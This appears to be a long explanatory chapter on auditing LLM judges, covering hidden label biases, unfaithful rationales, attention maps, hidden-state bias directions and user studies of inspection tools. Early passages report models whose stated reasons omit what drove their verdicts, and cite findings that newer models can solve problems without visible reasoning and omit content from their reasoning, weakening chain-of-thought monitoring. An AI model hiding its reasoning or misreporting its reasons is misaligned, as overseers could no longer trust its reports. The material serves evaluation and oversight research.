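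Every model had at least one hidden bias. All the gender biases favored women, and all the race or ethnicity biases favored minority applicants, mostly by 2 to 6 percentage points. The researchers also tested the method on planted biases by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favor or penalize a feature, either secretly or openly. The software found 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones.

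In the loan test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the changed decisions. The 12.4% figure probably understates how faithful the rationales were, because some decisions change by chance, and a faithful rationale for those would not need to mention religion.

The size and significance of the effect imply that about 350 of the 2,500 decisions changed, roughly 220 in favor of the minority religion and 130 against. If the 130 changed by chance, about as many of the 220 probably did too, which leaves about 90 that religion explains. About 43 of the 350 changes came with a mention of religion, so the share of religion-driven changes that came with one could be anywhere from zero to nearly half.

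Even the long reasoning that many newer models write before they answer may not show what produced the verdict, though it might seem better evidence than a short reason added afterward. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, warns that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any steps, math problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models were limited to problems that would take about six minutes.

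Recent models were also better at leaving content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though the institute has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, conclude from experiments at OpenAI that written reasoning will become harder to monitor as models improve. Choosing between two short answers is probably much easier than solving a 40-minute math problem, so a label could influence a judge without appearing in its reasoning.

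Asking the model to explain itself afterward may not help. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted a hint into a model's reasoning to make it leave an expected item out of a list, then asked the model why the item was missing. The paper classed each reply as disclosure, fabrication or evasion.

### Labels on summaries of equal quality

If one answer is better than the other, a rationale that praises it may be partly right even when a label decided the verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, removed most of this ambiguity by having a model write two paraphrases of the same summary. Two people who checked 100 of the pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. Five small open models then judged 1,000 pairs with various labels. The study calls a judge cue-invariant if

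P(r | X, C) = P(r | X) and E[φ(e) | X, C] = E[φ(e) | X]

where r is the verdict, e the explanation, X the texts and C the label, and φ is any measurable property of the explanation, such as its wording. In other words, a label should change neither the verdict nor what the judge writes about it. Tapwal and colleagues treat this as necessary for a reliable explanation but not sufficient. A judge could ignore every label and still misreport which part of the text it had relied on.

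One set of labels attributed summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to a traditional program. In other versions, the researchers reversed these labels, replaced them with a meaningless badge, or showed the reversed labels first and then the original ones. The table shows how many times out of 1,000 each judge preferred summary 1 when it answered directly.

| Judge | No labels | Summary 1 labeled as a language model's | Labels reversed |
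|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 |
| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The labels clearly changed the verdicts, but a preference for language models can't be the main reason, because the judges moved toward summary 1 whichever label it had. Position bias would explain this if summary 1 always came first, but according to the study, the order was randomized. Another table in the study shows the judges moving toward summary 2 when the labels were reversed, which is hard to reconcile with these counts.

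The study's main measure of label bias misses this pattern. It divides the movement toward the label's side by all the movement that the label caused:

label anchoring = movement toward the favored summary / all movement

Under reversed labels, a judge counts as following the label only when it moves toward summary 2. The direct judges therefore score close to 0, even though Mistral's choices of summary 1 rose from 550 to 1,000.

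Another measure tracks how much the explanation changes while the verdict stays the same:

explanation drift = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

Two unrelated explanations would score about 0.5, so the reported values of 0.75 to 0.81 are implausibly high for two comments on the same summaries. They may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount, a measure the study also defines.

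Tapwal and colleagues tested two remedies. In the first, structured reasoning, they told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the second, evidence locking, the judge had to write notes on each criterion with quotations from the texts, then score the summaries from those notes alone, without changing the notes.

Evidence locking made verdicts much more stable. After seeing reversed labels and then the original ones, judges changed 76 to 85% of their verdicts when they answered directly and 76 to 82% with structured reasoning, but only 5 to 22% with locked evidence. Much of this stability came from the judges calling 82 to 94% of the pairs ties. A tie is the right answer for most of these pairs, but these pairs can't show whether the judge would still notice a real difference.

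Structured reasoning sometimes made explanations more open to an irrelevant cue, even though a rationale that works through four criteria may look more trustworthy than a short one. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, 48 to 70% of the structured explanations cited the padding's apparent strengths, compared with 30 to 55% for direct answers and 15 to 26% with locked evidence.

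The study covers only summarization and has no confidence intervals or repeated runs with different random seeds. No one checked its measures of wording against human judgments, and it didn't measure the overhead of locking the evidence.

### Plotting mentions beside changes

A display that groups rationales can't show a cause that no rationale mentions. Suppose LLM Comparator grouped the 200 rationales that GPT-4o wrote for the factual pairs with date labels. None of the groups could be about dates. The answers labeled 2025 would win more often, apparently because they were clearer or more complete, and an inspector might conclude that they really were. A better clustering method wouldn't help, because the cause isn't in the rationales.

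The remedy is to plot the changes in the verdicts next to the mentions. On a scatter plot with one dot for each judge and cue, the horizontal axis can show the size of the net shift and the vertical axis the share of rationales that mention the cue. The results for factual answers would include dots near all four corners:

- **Large shift, no mentions:** GPT-4o with date labels, at 30% and 0%. Reading the rationales would never reveal this influence.
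- **Large shift, many mentions:** Qwen3-235B with date labels, at 32% and 57%. A reader could find this one.
- **Small shift, many mentions:** Qwen3-235B with ethnicity labels, at 3% and 46%. The rationales would raise an alarm that the verdicts don't support.
- **Small shift, no mentions:** GPT-4o with gender labels, at 2% and 0%.

The inspector also needs to see whether the mentions occur in the cases where the verdict changed. Suppose the teacher adds a citation to each of 100 essays and sorts the results using the rationales for the altered copies.

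| | Rationale mentions the citation | Rationale doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| **Score rose** | 6 | 34 |
| **Score didn't rise** | 9 | 51 |

The judge's rationales mention the citation for 15% of the essays whose scores rose and 15% of the others, so a mention is no evidence that the citation raised the score. If 10 of the 100 scores also rise when she reruns the original essays unchanged, about 10 of the 40 increases are probably noise, and the citation caused the other 30 or so. Even if all six mentions among the 40 increases belong to those 30, about 24 of the 30 rationales leave out the citation.

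Counting mentions by searching for "2025" would miss the phrase "up to date", though that phrase might refer to the answer's content and not its label. Arcuschin and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to decide whether a rationale cited a feature as a reason, and it matched human annotators on 84 of 100 samples. It had particular trouble with rationales from Grok 4.1 Fast, which often mentioned an applicant's background and then described it as irrelevant. The teacher should therefore read a sample of the rationales herself, especially those for scores that changed.

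The plot also includes only the cues that someone thought to test. A language model can propose more cues, but the list can still leave out the one that changed the verdict.

### Using an unfaithful rationale to check a score

A teacher who wants a correct grade may not care how the judge arrived at it. She can check a rationale's claim that the second paragraph contradicts the fourth by reading both. If the claim is true, it is useful even if it didn't affect the score. In the math cases from *RealMath-Eval*, the judge's comment was more accurate than its score, and a teacher who read the comment could have lowered the score herself.

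Zhang and colleagues found that feedback from judges can also improve answers. A judge chose one to three types of improvement from a fixed list and wrote specific advice, and the model that had written the answer then revised it once. The average score rose in all eight setups, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. These gains are measured against the first answers, so part of them may come from having a second attempt. The grading was also done by another language model. The advice could help whether or not it described how the judge would have scored the answer.

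Checking a judge's remarks against the answers works better for single remarks than for whole verdicts. Suppose answer A is clearer and answer B is more accurate, and the judge picks A because it is labeled 2025 but writes that A is clearer. A reader who checks will find that A is clearer and may accept the verdict without looking at accuracy. To guard against this, the reader can ask the judge for the best case for each answer and check both cases against the texts before looking at the verdict.

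## Reading attention maps and hidden states

A judge's written explanation may leave out what determined its score. Someone who runs an open model can instead inspect the numbers the model computed while producing the score. The most common display is the attention map, which colors each token by how much weight the model gives it when processing another token. Hidden states are harder to visualize, but researchers can alter them and see whether the score changes.

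### How attention weights work

A language model processes a text in layers, and each layer has several attention heads that work side by side. In each head, every token has a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers computed from its hidden state. The better one token's query matches another token's key, the more of the other token's value it receives:

weight of token j for token i = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

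where qᵢ is the query of token i, kⱼ is the key of token j, d is the length of each key, and the sum runs over all the tokens that i can draw on. This function, called softmax, makes every weight positive and makes the weights add up to 1.

Suppose a token attends to three others, "clear", "but" and "wrong", with match scores (q · k / √d) of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so an attention map would show "clear" in the darkest color.

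The head then multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results. Real values are long lists, but suppose each is a single number: 0.1 for "clear", 1 for "but" and 3 for "wrong". The contributions are 0.07, 0.24 and 0.27. "Wrong" contributes the most even though it has the smallest weight. The map wouldn't show this, because it leaves out the values.

### Millions of weights

The judges in iScore, the tool for inspecting scores of student summaries, use Longformer, a model built for long texts. They have 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and most tokens attend only to others inside a window that slides along the text. A textbook passage and its summary might have 700 tokens, which with a 256-token window gives 700 × 256 × 12 × 12, or about 26 million attention weights. Without the window there would be about 70 million. Many of the textbook sections, together with their summaries,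 exceed 4,000 tokens and produce over 150 million weights even with the window.

iScore makes this manageable by showing the weights for one selected token at a time. Two heat maps list the surrounding tokens from top to bottom. One has a column for each layer and the other has a column for each head, and darker purple means a higher weight. Choosing layer 2 in the layer map updates the head map to show the heads of layer 2. Below the heat maps, the tool prints the whole text and underlines each token in purple according to its weight at the chosen layer and head. Clicking another token redraws everything.

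Gold outlines mark the tokens with global attention, which connect to the whole text regardless of the window. Bright red marks a weight of exactly zero, which softmax can't produce, so red points to rounding or a blocked connection. One summary has 100,800 possible views (700 tokens times 144 combinations of layer and head), so even with these aids, a user who tries a few dozen can easily stop at one that fits a hunch.

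Seo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *A Sentence-Level Visualization of Attention in Large Language Models*, present a tool named SAVIS that combines the weights by sentence. For each pair of sentences, it keeps only the highest weight:

attention between two sentences = highest weight across all layers, heads and pairs of their tokens

SAVIS draws each sentence pair as a dot whose color shows the attention. Hovering over a dot shows the two sentences, and users can then open the token weights for that pair. In one example, a Wikipedia article has 2,233 tokens in 50 sentences. A map of every token pair would have about 5 million cells, while a map of sentence pairs has 2,500.

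Seo and colleagues chose the maximum because heads often specialize, and an average could hide a strong signal from one of them. The drawback is that a single high weight can decide the color and make two sentences look closely connected. In a model with 144 heads in total, two sentences of 20 tokens each have 57,600 weights between them. Longer sentences have more weights, and so more chances of a high one. The strongest weight may also come from a head that hardly matters, since the paper cites research in which removing up to 60% of the heads did little harm to a model's performance.

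### Using SAVIS to correct ratings

Public relations practitioners used SAVIS to inspect ratings by Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. The model rated 100 public comments on a US environmental law as 0 or 1 for trust and three similar qualities. One comment strongly supported the law, but the model gave it a 0 for trust. The map showed attention of only 0.06 between the rating and the sentence expressing that support, which suggested that the sentence had little effect on the rating.

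The practitioners changed the prompt so that the model reasoned before rating, and average accuracy rose from 77.5% to 94%. In one case after the change, the attention between the rating and the conclusion of the reasoning was 1.0. The rating also had attention of 0.28 to an example rating in the prompt, and it might be worth checking whether that example had an unwanted influence. But asking a model to reason first is a common remedy, so the practitioners might have achieved the same gain without looking at the attention map.

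A comparison with 20 participants gives somewhat better evidence. The participants had an hour with each of two sets of texts to find errors in the ratings and revise the prompt. These are the averages for the environmental comments. BertViz is an older tool that displays attention between tokens.

| Tool | Errors found | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No visualization | 1.5 | 83.1% |
| BertViz | 5.3 | 86.3% |
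| SAVIS | 7.2 | 88.5% |
| SAVIS and BertViz | 8.8 | 91.8% |

The gap between SAVIS and no visualization is large, but the attention weights may not fully explain it. SAVIS also puts related sentences side by side, which makes them easier to read and compare. Giving some participants the same display with shuffled weights would separate the two effects. The paper doesn't explain how participants were assigned to the tools. It also mentions no separate comments for testing the revised prompts, so some of the prompts may suit only the 100 comments in the study.

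### A fault in the settings

One of the engineers who tried iScore was fairly new to deep learning and wanted to confirm that his models worked as intended. He used the attention display to see how the Content model connected summaries with their source texts. In the last layers, attention weights were high only near the selected token and faded with distance. He had expected source tokens to attend to the entire summary in every layer, regardless of distance. The same pattern appeared with other summaries and in the Wording model.

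He then dragged the slider from token to token and watched the window move across the text. By default, only the classification token at the start of the input, which the model uses to produce its score, had global attention. He retrained the model with global attention on every token in the summary, and used the same setting for scoring. The r² of the Content scores rose from 0.79 to 0.82.

Here, r² is the share of the variation in the experts' scores that the model accounts for. Coscia and colleagues call the change a gain of three percentage points in accuracy, but r² doesn't measure how many scores are correct. The unexplained share fell from 0.21 to 0.18, or by about a seventh. They don't report repeated training runs, and retraining from a different random start can also change r² a little, so the new setting may not have caused the whole gain.

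The attention map was good evidence in this case because the engineer wanted to know which tokens could exchange information directly. The model's settings determine this before it processes any text, and a map of the attention weights shows it reliably. He could have found the same information in the model's configuration, but he had no reason to look there until he saw the map.

The same window applied to every summary, so the map can't explain why one scored 0.4 and another −1.1. A missing connection doesn't prove that a passage had no effect on the score, because information can still travel through the classification token or in short steps from layer to layer. To find out what lowered one student's score, the engineer would have to edit that student's summary and score it again.

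### Punctuation, noise and attention sinks

Another engineer found that punctuation marks always had a dark purple underline in the final layers. That seems to fit the sharp drop in scores when punctuation was missing, but the drop may have had little to do with those weights.

High weights on punctuation are common in language models. Softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head has to assign its full weight even when nothing in the text is useful to it. In many models, that weight goes to the first token or to punctuation, whatever the text is about. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. Their values are often small, so like "clear" in the example above, they have a large weight but contribute little. StreamingLLM, a framework that Coscia and colleagues mention, relies on sinks to help models handle longer texts.

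Sinks may also explain why one of the iScore engineers complained of constant noise in the attention weights and couldn't tell which patterns rose above it. The engineers suggested adding statistical tests, and Coscia and colleagues propose highlighting weights far from the average. Comparing each token with others of its kind would also help. If periods average a weight of 0.40 in a given head and the period after a false claim has 0.42, only the extra 0.02 needs explaining.

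SAVIS is especially vulnerable to sinks because it keeps only the highest weight. If the first token of a document is a sink, the first sentence will look closely connected to all the others.

### Attention to a model's own answers

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, looked to attention for an explanation of why judges favor their own answers. They measured the bias as

self-preference = judge's win rate for its own answers − reference win rate for the same answers

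The combined verdict of three other models served as the reference, and it matched human choices in 74 of 100 test cases. On instructions from the AlpacaEval test set, Llama-3.1-8B had a self-preference of 25.6 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was further trained to follow instructions.

The researchers then had both models judge answers the two had written, and averaged the attention on each answer at each layer. Both judges gave more attention to the Instruct model's answers, perhaps because these were generally better. But each judge gave its own answers more attention than the other judge gave them. Chen and colleagues conclude that the extra attention contributes to self-preference.

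The evidence for that is only correlational, because the study measured the attention weights without changing them. Text that a model wrote itself may be easier for it to process, and this could raise both the attention and the score without one causing the other. The results also fit poorly with a simple causal explanation, because both judges gave their own answers extra attention but only one had much self-preference.

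The study's prompts could explain part of the pattern, because those for models without the further training began with two worked examples, which take up some of the attention. That might be why Llama-3.1-8B gave the Instruct model's answers less attention than the Instruct model did, but it can't explain why Llama-3.1-8B gave its own answers more attention.

Researchers could test whether attention causes self-preference by reducing the attention weights on a judge's own answer while it runs and checking whether its preference shrinks. Chen and colleagues instead had another model rewrite both sets of answers in the same style, and Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference in comparisons with a larger Llama fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. An easy next step would be to measure attention before and after the rewriting. If the preference fell but the extra attention remained, attention would be an unlikely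 cause.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's output. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this mostly on recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word. These networks had a single set of attention weights just before the output. The tasks included telling positive movie reviews from negative ones and answering questions about news articles.

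One study started from the premise that if attention explains a prediction, the words with high attention weights should also matter by other measures. It ranked the words in each text by attention, by gradient, and by how much the output changed without the word. It then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. On movie reviews, tau was about 0.37 between attention and gradients and about 0.30 between attention and word removal. On a set of newsgroup posts, both figures were close to 0.1. Gradients and word removal agreed with each other better than either did with attention.

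Jain and Wallace also reasoned that different attention weights should lead to a different prediction. In one negative review, the network put a high weight on "waste" and gave a 1% probability that the review was positive. They found another set of weights that highlighted "was" instead and gave the same 1%. Even shuffling the weights at random changed the probability by a median of only 0.006. Readers could therefore attribute the same prediction to different words, depending on which map they saw.

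The network's design helps explain this. When the network applies attention, the hidden state for "was" already contains information about the rest of the review, so a high weight on "was" can still bring in the effect of "waste". In a simpler network, where each hidden state came from one word, tau between attention and gradients on the movie reviews rose to about 0.65. Transformers also mix information between words, in every layer, so judges are likely to have the same problem.

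Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the ranking results convincing but objected to the swapped weights. A trained network computes its weights with parameters that it learned together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace searched for new weights separately for each text, independently of those parameters. The reviews averaged 179 words and the output was a single number, so unsurprisingly many sets of weights give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention can offer one explanation of a prediction without being the only one.

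They also checked whether the networks needed attention by giving every word the same weight. On two sets of news texts, accuracy hardly changed (for instance, from 0.964 to 0.960 on one measure), so swapping the weights on those texts could prove little. On hospital records of patients with and without diabetes, accuracy fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They then trained eight networks from different random starts to see how much attention varies by itself. It varied a lot for some of the diabetes records, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found there less remarkable.

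In their most informative test, they trained a whole network to make predictions similar to the original's with different attention weights. It succeeded, but its weights differed less from the original's than those found separately for each text. They then gave several sets of weights to a simple model that looks at each word separately. The table shows that model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms.

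| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes records | Anemia records | Single sentences | Movie reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights worked better than the alternative ones on three of the four tasks, so they evidently contain information about which words matter. On the anemia records, the alternative weights worked just as well. The test also measures how useful the weights are for a task in general, but someone questioning a single score needs to know which words determined that score. A word can be informative about movie reviews in general without having determined the network's output for a particular review.

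Later work has also been critical of attention as an explanation. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) lists the tests by Jain and Wallace among the investigations that cast doubt on it. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) ran experiments with people, using only tasks where attention agrees well with other measures of importance. Even for these tasks, they concluded that attention maps were unsuitable as explanations for increasing people's trust and reliance. However, this result concerns the effect on readers, and a correct explanation could also fail to increase trust.

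The 2019 experiments don't transfer directly to today's judges, which have many layers of attention and also pass each token's hidden state forward outside the attention heads. But there is no good reason to assume that a map of one head is more trustworthy than a map of a network's only set of attention weights. A dark word is best treated as a candidate to test by editing. If hiding it changes the score no more than hiding a pale word of the same kind, the map has probably highlighted the wrong word.

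### Bias in the hidden states

Attention weights show how a model combines information, and hidden states contain the result. In Llama-3.1-8B, each of the 32 layers computes a new hidden state for every token, which is a list of 4,096 numbers. Xu and colleagues shifted judges' scores with cues such as reviewers' opinions and invented citations. They recorded the hidden state of the last token before the score in three open models and report most of the results for Llama.

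Xu and colleagues drew these lists on a flat map using multidimensional scaling, which tries to preserve the distances between points. The original answers formed a tight cluster, and most of the answers with added cues lay far from it, whether the cue was favorable or unfavorable. Coloring the points by score or question set showed no matching pattern. But the picture may depend on the method. The researchers write that principal component analysis, another way to reduce the number of dimensions, gives the same picture, though elsewhere they report that it leaves the groups mixed together.

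A clear separation shows only that the model's hidden states encode the cue. A classifier that read the hidden states could almost perfectly distinguish the original answers from those with unfavorable cues, even when the score stayed the same. A dot far from the main cluster therefore does not necessarily represent an unfair score.

For evidence about the scores themselves, Xu and colleagues looked for a direction in the hidden states that goes with a change in score. They took the pairs in which a cue had moved the score by at least two points and subtracted the original hidden state from the altered one. One way to get a direction is to average these differences and scale the result to length 1. The projection of a hidden state h onto a direction v is then a single number:

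projection = h · v

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers and v were (0.6, 0.8). An original answer at (1, 2) would have a projection of 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2, and an altered copy at (4, 6) would have a projection of 2.4 + 4.8 = 7.2. An inspector could plot the projections of all answers along a line, which is easier to read than a map and has a definite meaning. The line still simplifies a lot, because for each of five cues Xu and colleagues examined, the main direction covered only 39 to 47% of the variation in the differences, and it took five directions to cover more than 80%.

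### Adding and subtracting a direction

A direction that goes with biased scores could be a side effect of the bias. To test whether it can change the score, Xu and colleagues altered the hidden state in one layer while the model was running:

new hidden state = h + αv

where α sets the size of the change. In the two-number example, adding 5v to the original answer at (1, 2) moves it to (4, 6), exactly where the altered copy was. The text of the answer stays the same. If the score drops anyway, the change in the hidden state must have caused it.

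The scores did drop. For comparison, Xu and colleagues also made changes of the same size in random directions and in directions taken from other cues. The table shows how far the scores moved on the 10-point scale, measured as the average gap between the sorted scores before and after each change.

| Unfavorable cue | Its own direction | Other cues' directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
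| Most reviewers disliked the answer | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| The author is, for example, an extremist | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Sources are missing | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Nobody has reviewed this raw AI output | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

For the six cues tested this way, the bias direction moved scores about 6 to 11 times as far as random directions did. The paper describes the gap as at least tenfold, but only the cue about reviewers reaches that. Directions from other cues moved scores more than random directions but less than the cue's own direction, so the cues seem to affect the score partly in the same way. This overlap may be little more than a general push toward lower scores, since the researchers had selected pairs in which the score fell sharply.

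Subtracting the direction from answers with an unfavorable cue moved their scores back toward the original ones. It closed 52 to 62% of the gap for three cues, and 45 to 54% on answers that Xu and colleagues had not used to calculate the direction. Having a model rewrite the answers to remove the cue closed only 9 to 15%. The subtraction also disturbed the ranking of the answers. For the cue about reviewers, the corrected scores had a rank correlation of only 0.67 with the original scores. Applying the subtraction to every answer would probably also inflate scores that had been fair.

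Xu and colleagues conclude that the direction is sufficient to change scores, but they don't claim it is the only way a cue affects them. Their evidence is still stronger than that of the attention study of self-preference, because they changed the internal numbers and compared the effect with that of other changes of the same size.

### Predicting which scores will be unfair

The same projections can help find suspicious scores. Xu and colleagues fit a linear model to the projections from every layer to predict whether a cue would lower an answer's score by at least one point. They trained it on six sets of questions and tested it on three others.

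On the three unseen sets, the predictor had an AUC of 0.82. This means that 82% of the time, it assigns a higher risk to an answer whose score fell than to one whose score didn't. Guessing would give 0.50. A text-based detector, GPT-4o mini reading only the altered answer, had an AUC of 0.63 on the whole test and 0.62 on the three unseen sets. When other sets of questions were held out, the linear predictor's AUC was between 0.80 and 0.83, so the result doesn't depend much on the choice of sets.

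The comparison with the text-based detector is uneven because GPT-4o mini had no training on the task, while the linear predictor learned from this judge's scores. A text classifier trained on the same cases would be a fairer comparison. The bias directions may also matter less than the rest of the hidden state. Another linear predictor, which used a general summary of the hidden states without the bias directions, had an AUC of 0.84 on the whole test, compared with 0.85 for the projections.

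The unseen sets contained new questions but the same seven kinds of cue, so they don't show whether the predictor would catch a bias absent from its training. A teacher with an open judge could fit a predictor to her matched pairs with and without citations, then use it to decide which of her 5,000 essays to check first. It would be much less useful for finding a bias she had never suspected.

Unlike an attention map, a projection gives one number per answer, and researchers can test it by changing the hidden state and by predicting new scores. It doesn't show which words affected the score, so the teacher would still have to read the essays it flags and edit them to find the cause. Both methods require access to the model's internals, so they can't be used on closed commercial judges.

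An open model is a limited stand-in for a closed one. Xu and colleagues aligned the hidden states of their three open models and compared the directions for the same cue. The cosine similarity between models was 0.47 to 0.62, well above chance but far below the similarity of over 0.91 within a single model. A bias direction found in Llama is therefore only a hint about what a closed judge might do, and the teacher would have to test that judge with matched pairs.

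## What user studies show about trust

Tools for inspecting judges should help people calibrate their trust, which means relying on a judge when it is right and doubting it when it is wrong. Developers often hope these tools will build trust in automated scoring, but more trust is an improvement only if the scores are accurate, so a good tool should sometimes make people trust a judge less.

### Trusting more and deciding better

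In an invented example, a judge passes or fails 100 essays and gets 80 right. Two teachers check all the verdicts and decide which to accept.

| | Teacher A | Teacher B |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted (of 80) | 77 | 74 |
| Wrong verdicts accepted (of 20) | 18 | 4 |
| All verdicts accepted | 95 | 78 |
| Correct decisions | 79 | 90 |

The last row comes from a simple sum:

correct decisions = right verdicts accepted + wrong verdicts rejected

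Teacher A accepts 77 right verdicts and rejects 2 wrong ones, for a total of 79 correct decisions. Teacher B accepts 74 right verdicts and rejects 16 wrong ones, for a total of 90. Teacher A trusts the judge more and would probably say so in a questionnaire, but she would have done slightly better by accepting all 100 verdicts without reading anything.

Another measure compares how often each teacher accepts the two kinds of verdict:

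discrimination = share of right verdicts accepted − share of wrong verdicts accepted

Teacher A's score is about 6 percentage points (96% − 90%) and Teacher B's is about 73 (93% − 20%). Someone who accepted verdicts at random would score about zero, however many they accepted, so trust alone does not raise the score.

Researchers can calculate these figures only if they know which verdicts were right. The studies of iScore, Evalet and ExCritique had no correct verdicts to compare against. They collected people's opinions and counted the problems people reported.

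### A month with iScore

Coscia and colleagues gave iScore to three engineers for a month, then interviewed each for one to two hours. The engineers had helped design the tool and used it on summary-scoring models their own team had built. All three said that perturbation, the feature that edits a text and shows how the score changes, inspired the most trust. One added that the attention display had not made the model completely transparent.

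An engineer explained that perturbation lets users test their trust in the model by trying adversarial examples, which are inputs meant to trick it. This is a good reason to prefer perturbation to attention maps. Someone who edits a summary can predict what should happen to the score and find out that the prediction was wrong, whereas many different attention maps can look reasonable.

One engineer also said that examples of the model at work make it easier to convince stakeholders. This reason is less reassuring, because ten edits that worked will be equally convincing whether the model fails on 1% or 30% of the others.

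The interviewers may also have encouraged favorable answers by asking how iScore promoted trust, which assumes that it did. The engineers belonged to the research team, and all the authors discussed the interview themes, so the engineers probably helped interpret their own answers. Like the observational study of LLM Comparator, this study did not compare its tool with another.

The study's clearest improvement to a model came from the attention display, which led one engineer to notice a wrong setting and retrain the model. Participants trusted a different feature most, although the attention display exposed the most important fault. How much people trust a display may be a poor guide to how well it will help them find errors.

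### Ten people with Evalet

Kim and colleagues ran a more controlled study of Evalet, the tool that rates separate passages of a text. Ten people who had worked on projects with language models each used both Evalet and a version that gave a single score and explanation for each text. The second version also highlighted relevant passages and had a map with one dot per text. Both versions used the same ratings, so any difference between them can't be due to a better judge.

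The participants reviewed 100 short horror stories with one version and 100 advertisements with the other, all written by GPT-4o mini. For each set, they had 15 minutes to list problems in the texts and in the evaluations, such as explanations they disagreed with or inconsistent ratings. They then had 10 minutes to correct two faults in the judge that the researchers had pointed out. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two versions were equally good.

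| Average result | Evalet | Whole-text version | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems found in the evaluations | 3.40 | 2.30 | 0.04 |
| Problems found in the texts | 2.70 | 3.60 | 0.09 |
| Confidence in resolving the problems in the texts (1 to 7) | 5.10 | 3.00 | 0.04 |
| Perceived workload (1 to 7) | 4.58 | 4.72 | 0.62 |
| Test cases corrected, advertisements | 77.0% | 72.7% | not tested |
| Test cases corrected, horror stories | 24.9% | 37.7% | not tested |

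Participants found 1.10 more problems in the evaluations when they used Evalet. The reported figures imply a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 2.1, so the benefit could be very small or nearly twice as large. They also found fewer problems in the texts, though that difference was not significant. The combined total was 6.1 problems with Evalet and 5.9 without it, so the tool may mainly have shifted people's attention from the texts to the judge. That would still be useful to someone whose job is to check the judge.

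Evalet also gives people more to disagree with, because each text has several ratings instead of one. If a person objects to one rating in 20, a longer list will produce more objections even if the display doesn't make errors easier to see. The researchers counted only distinct problems, which reduces this effect, but they did not check whether the judge was wrong in each case.

In the correction task, the researchers told people what to fix, so it tested whether they could repair a fault but not whether they could find one. Only five people tried each combination of task and version. Averaged over the two tasks, the success rate was 51% with Evalet and 55% with the whole-text version. Kim and colleagues attribute Evalet's poor result on horror stories to a limit of the tool, which adds whole passages as examples for the judge. In the whole-text version, people could select just the phrase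 that mattered.

The best evidence about calibration is in the interviews. One participant didn't trust the judge more with Evalet but said that "it is easier to verify my trust". With the whole-text version, the same person moved on if a text scored 100% and the summary seemed to make sense. Another participant didn't trust the explanations in that version, so they ignored them. Neither habit depends on whether the judge was right about a particular text.

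These remarks suggest that Evalet helped people decide when to rely on the judge, but they are too few to show that people's decisions improved. Seven of the ten participants also used the scores to choose which texts to open, often those with 0% or 100%. Someone who does this will miss errors that lead to an ordinary score. People opened texts less often with Evalet, about 21 times versus 34, and some said they lost sight of the bigger picture. Opening the texts matters because the passage ratings can't show what the judge overlooked.

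### Sixteen people with ExCritique

Hossain and colleagues compared ExCritique with a spreadsheet-like display. The 16 participants, 12 of them PhD students, had ten minutes with each display to find problems in a model's explanations of its answers or in the automated scores for those explanations. The spreadsheet-like display contained the same images, explanations, scores and supporting evidence as ExCritique. Participants could sort its rows and see the overall score distributions, but they couldn't filter cases by selecting part of a chart.

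Participants flagged an average of 2.44 cases with ExCritique and 1.69 with the spreadsheet (p = 0.04; 95% interval for the difference, 0.04 to 1.47). They opened a similar number of cases with each tool, 6.25 and 5.56 on average, so they flagged about 39% of the cases they opened with ExCritique and 30% with the spreadsheet. The filters probably helped people choose suspicious cases more than they helped them read faster. One participant needed only two clicks to find cases that scored high on one measure and low on another, which took tedious scrolling in the spreadsheet.

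The instructions suited the tool, though, because they encouraged people to look for extreme scores and for cases where the three scores disagreed, which ExCritique's filters are built to find. The tool might not make it easier to find a fault in a case with three ordinary scores. Hossain and colleagues also counted complaints about the explanations together with complaints about the scores, so the 2.44 cases don't measure how many faults people noticed in the scoring alone. They say the counts reflect participants' judgments, not verified errors.

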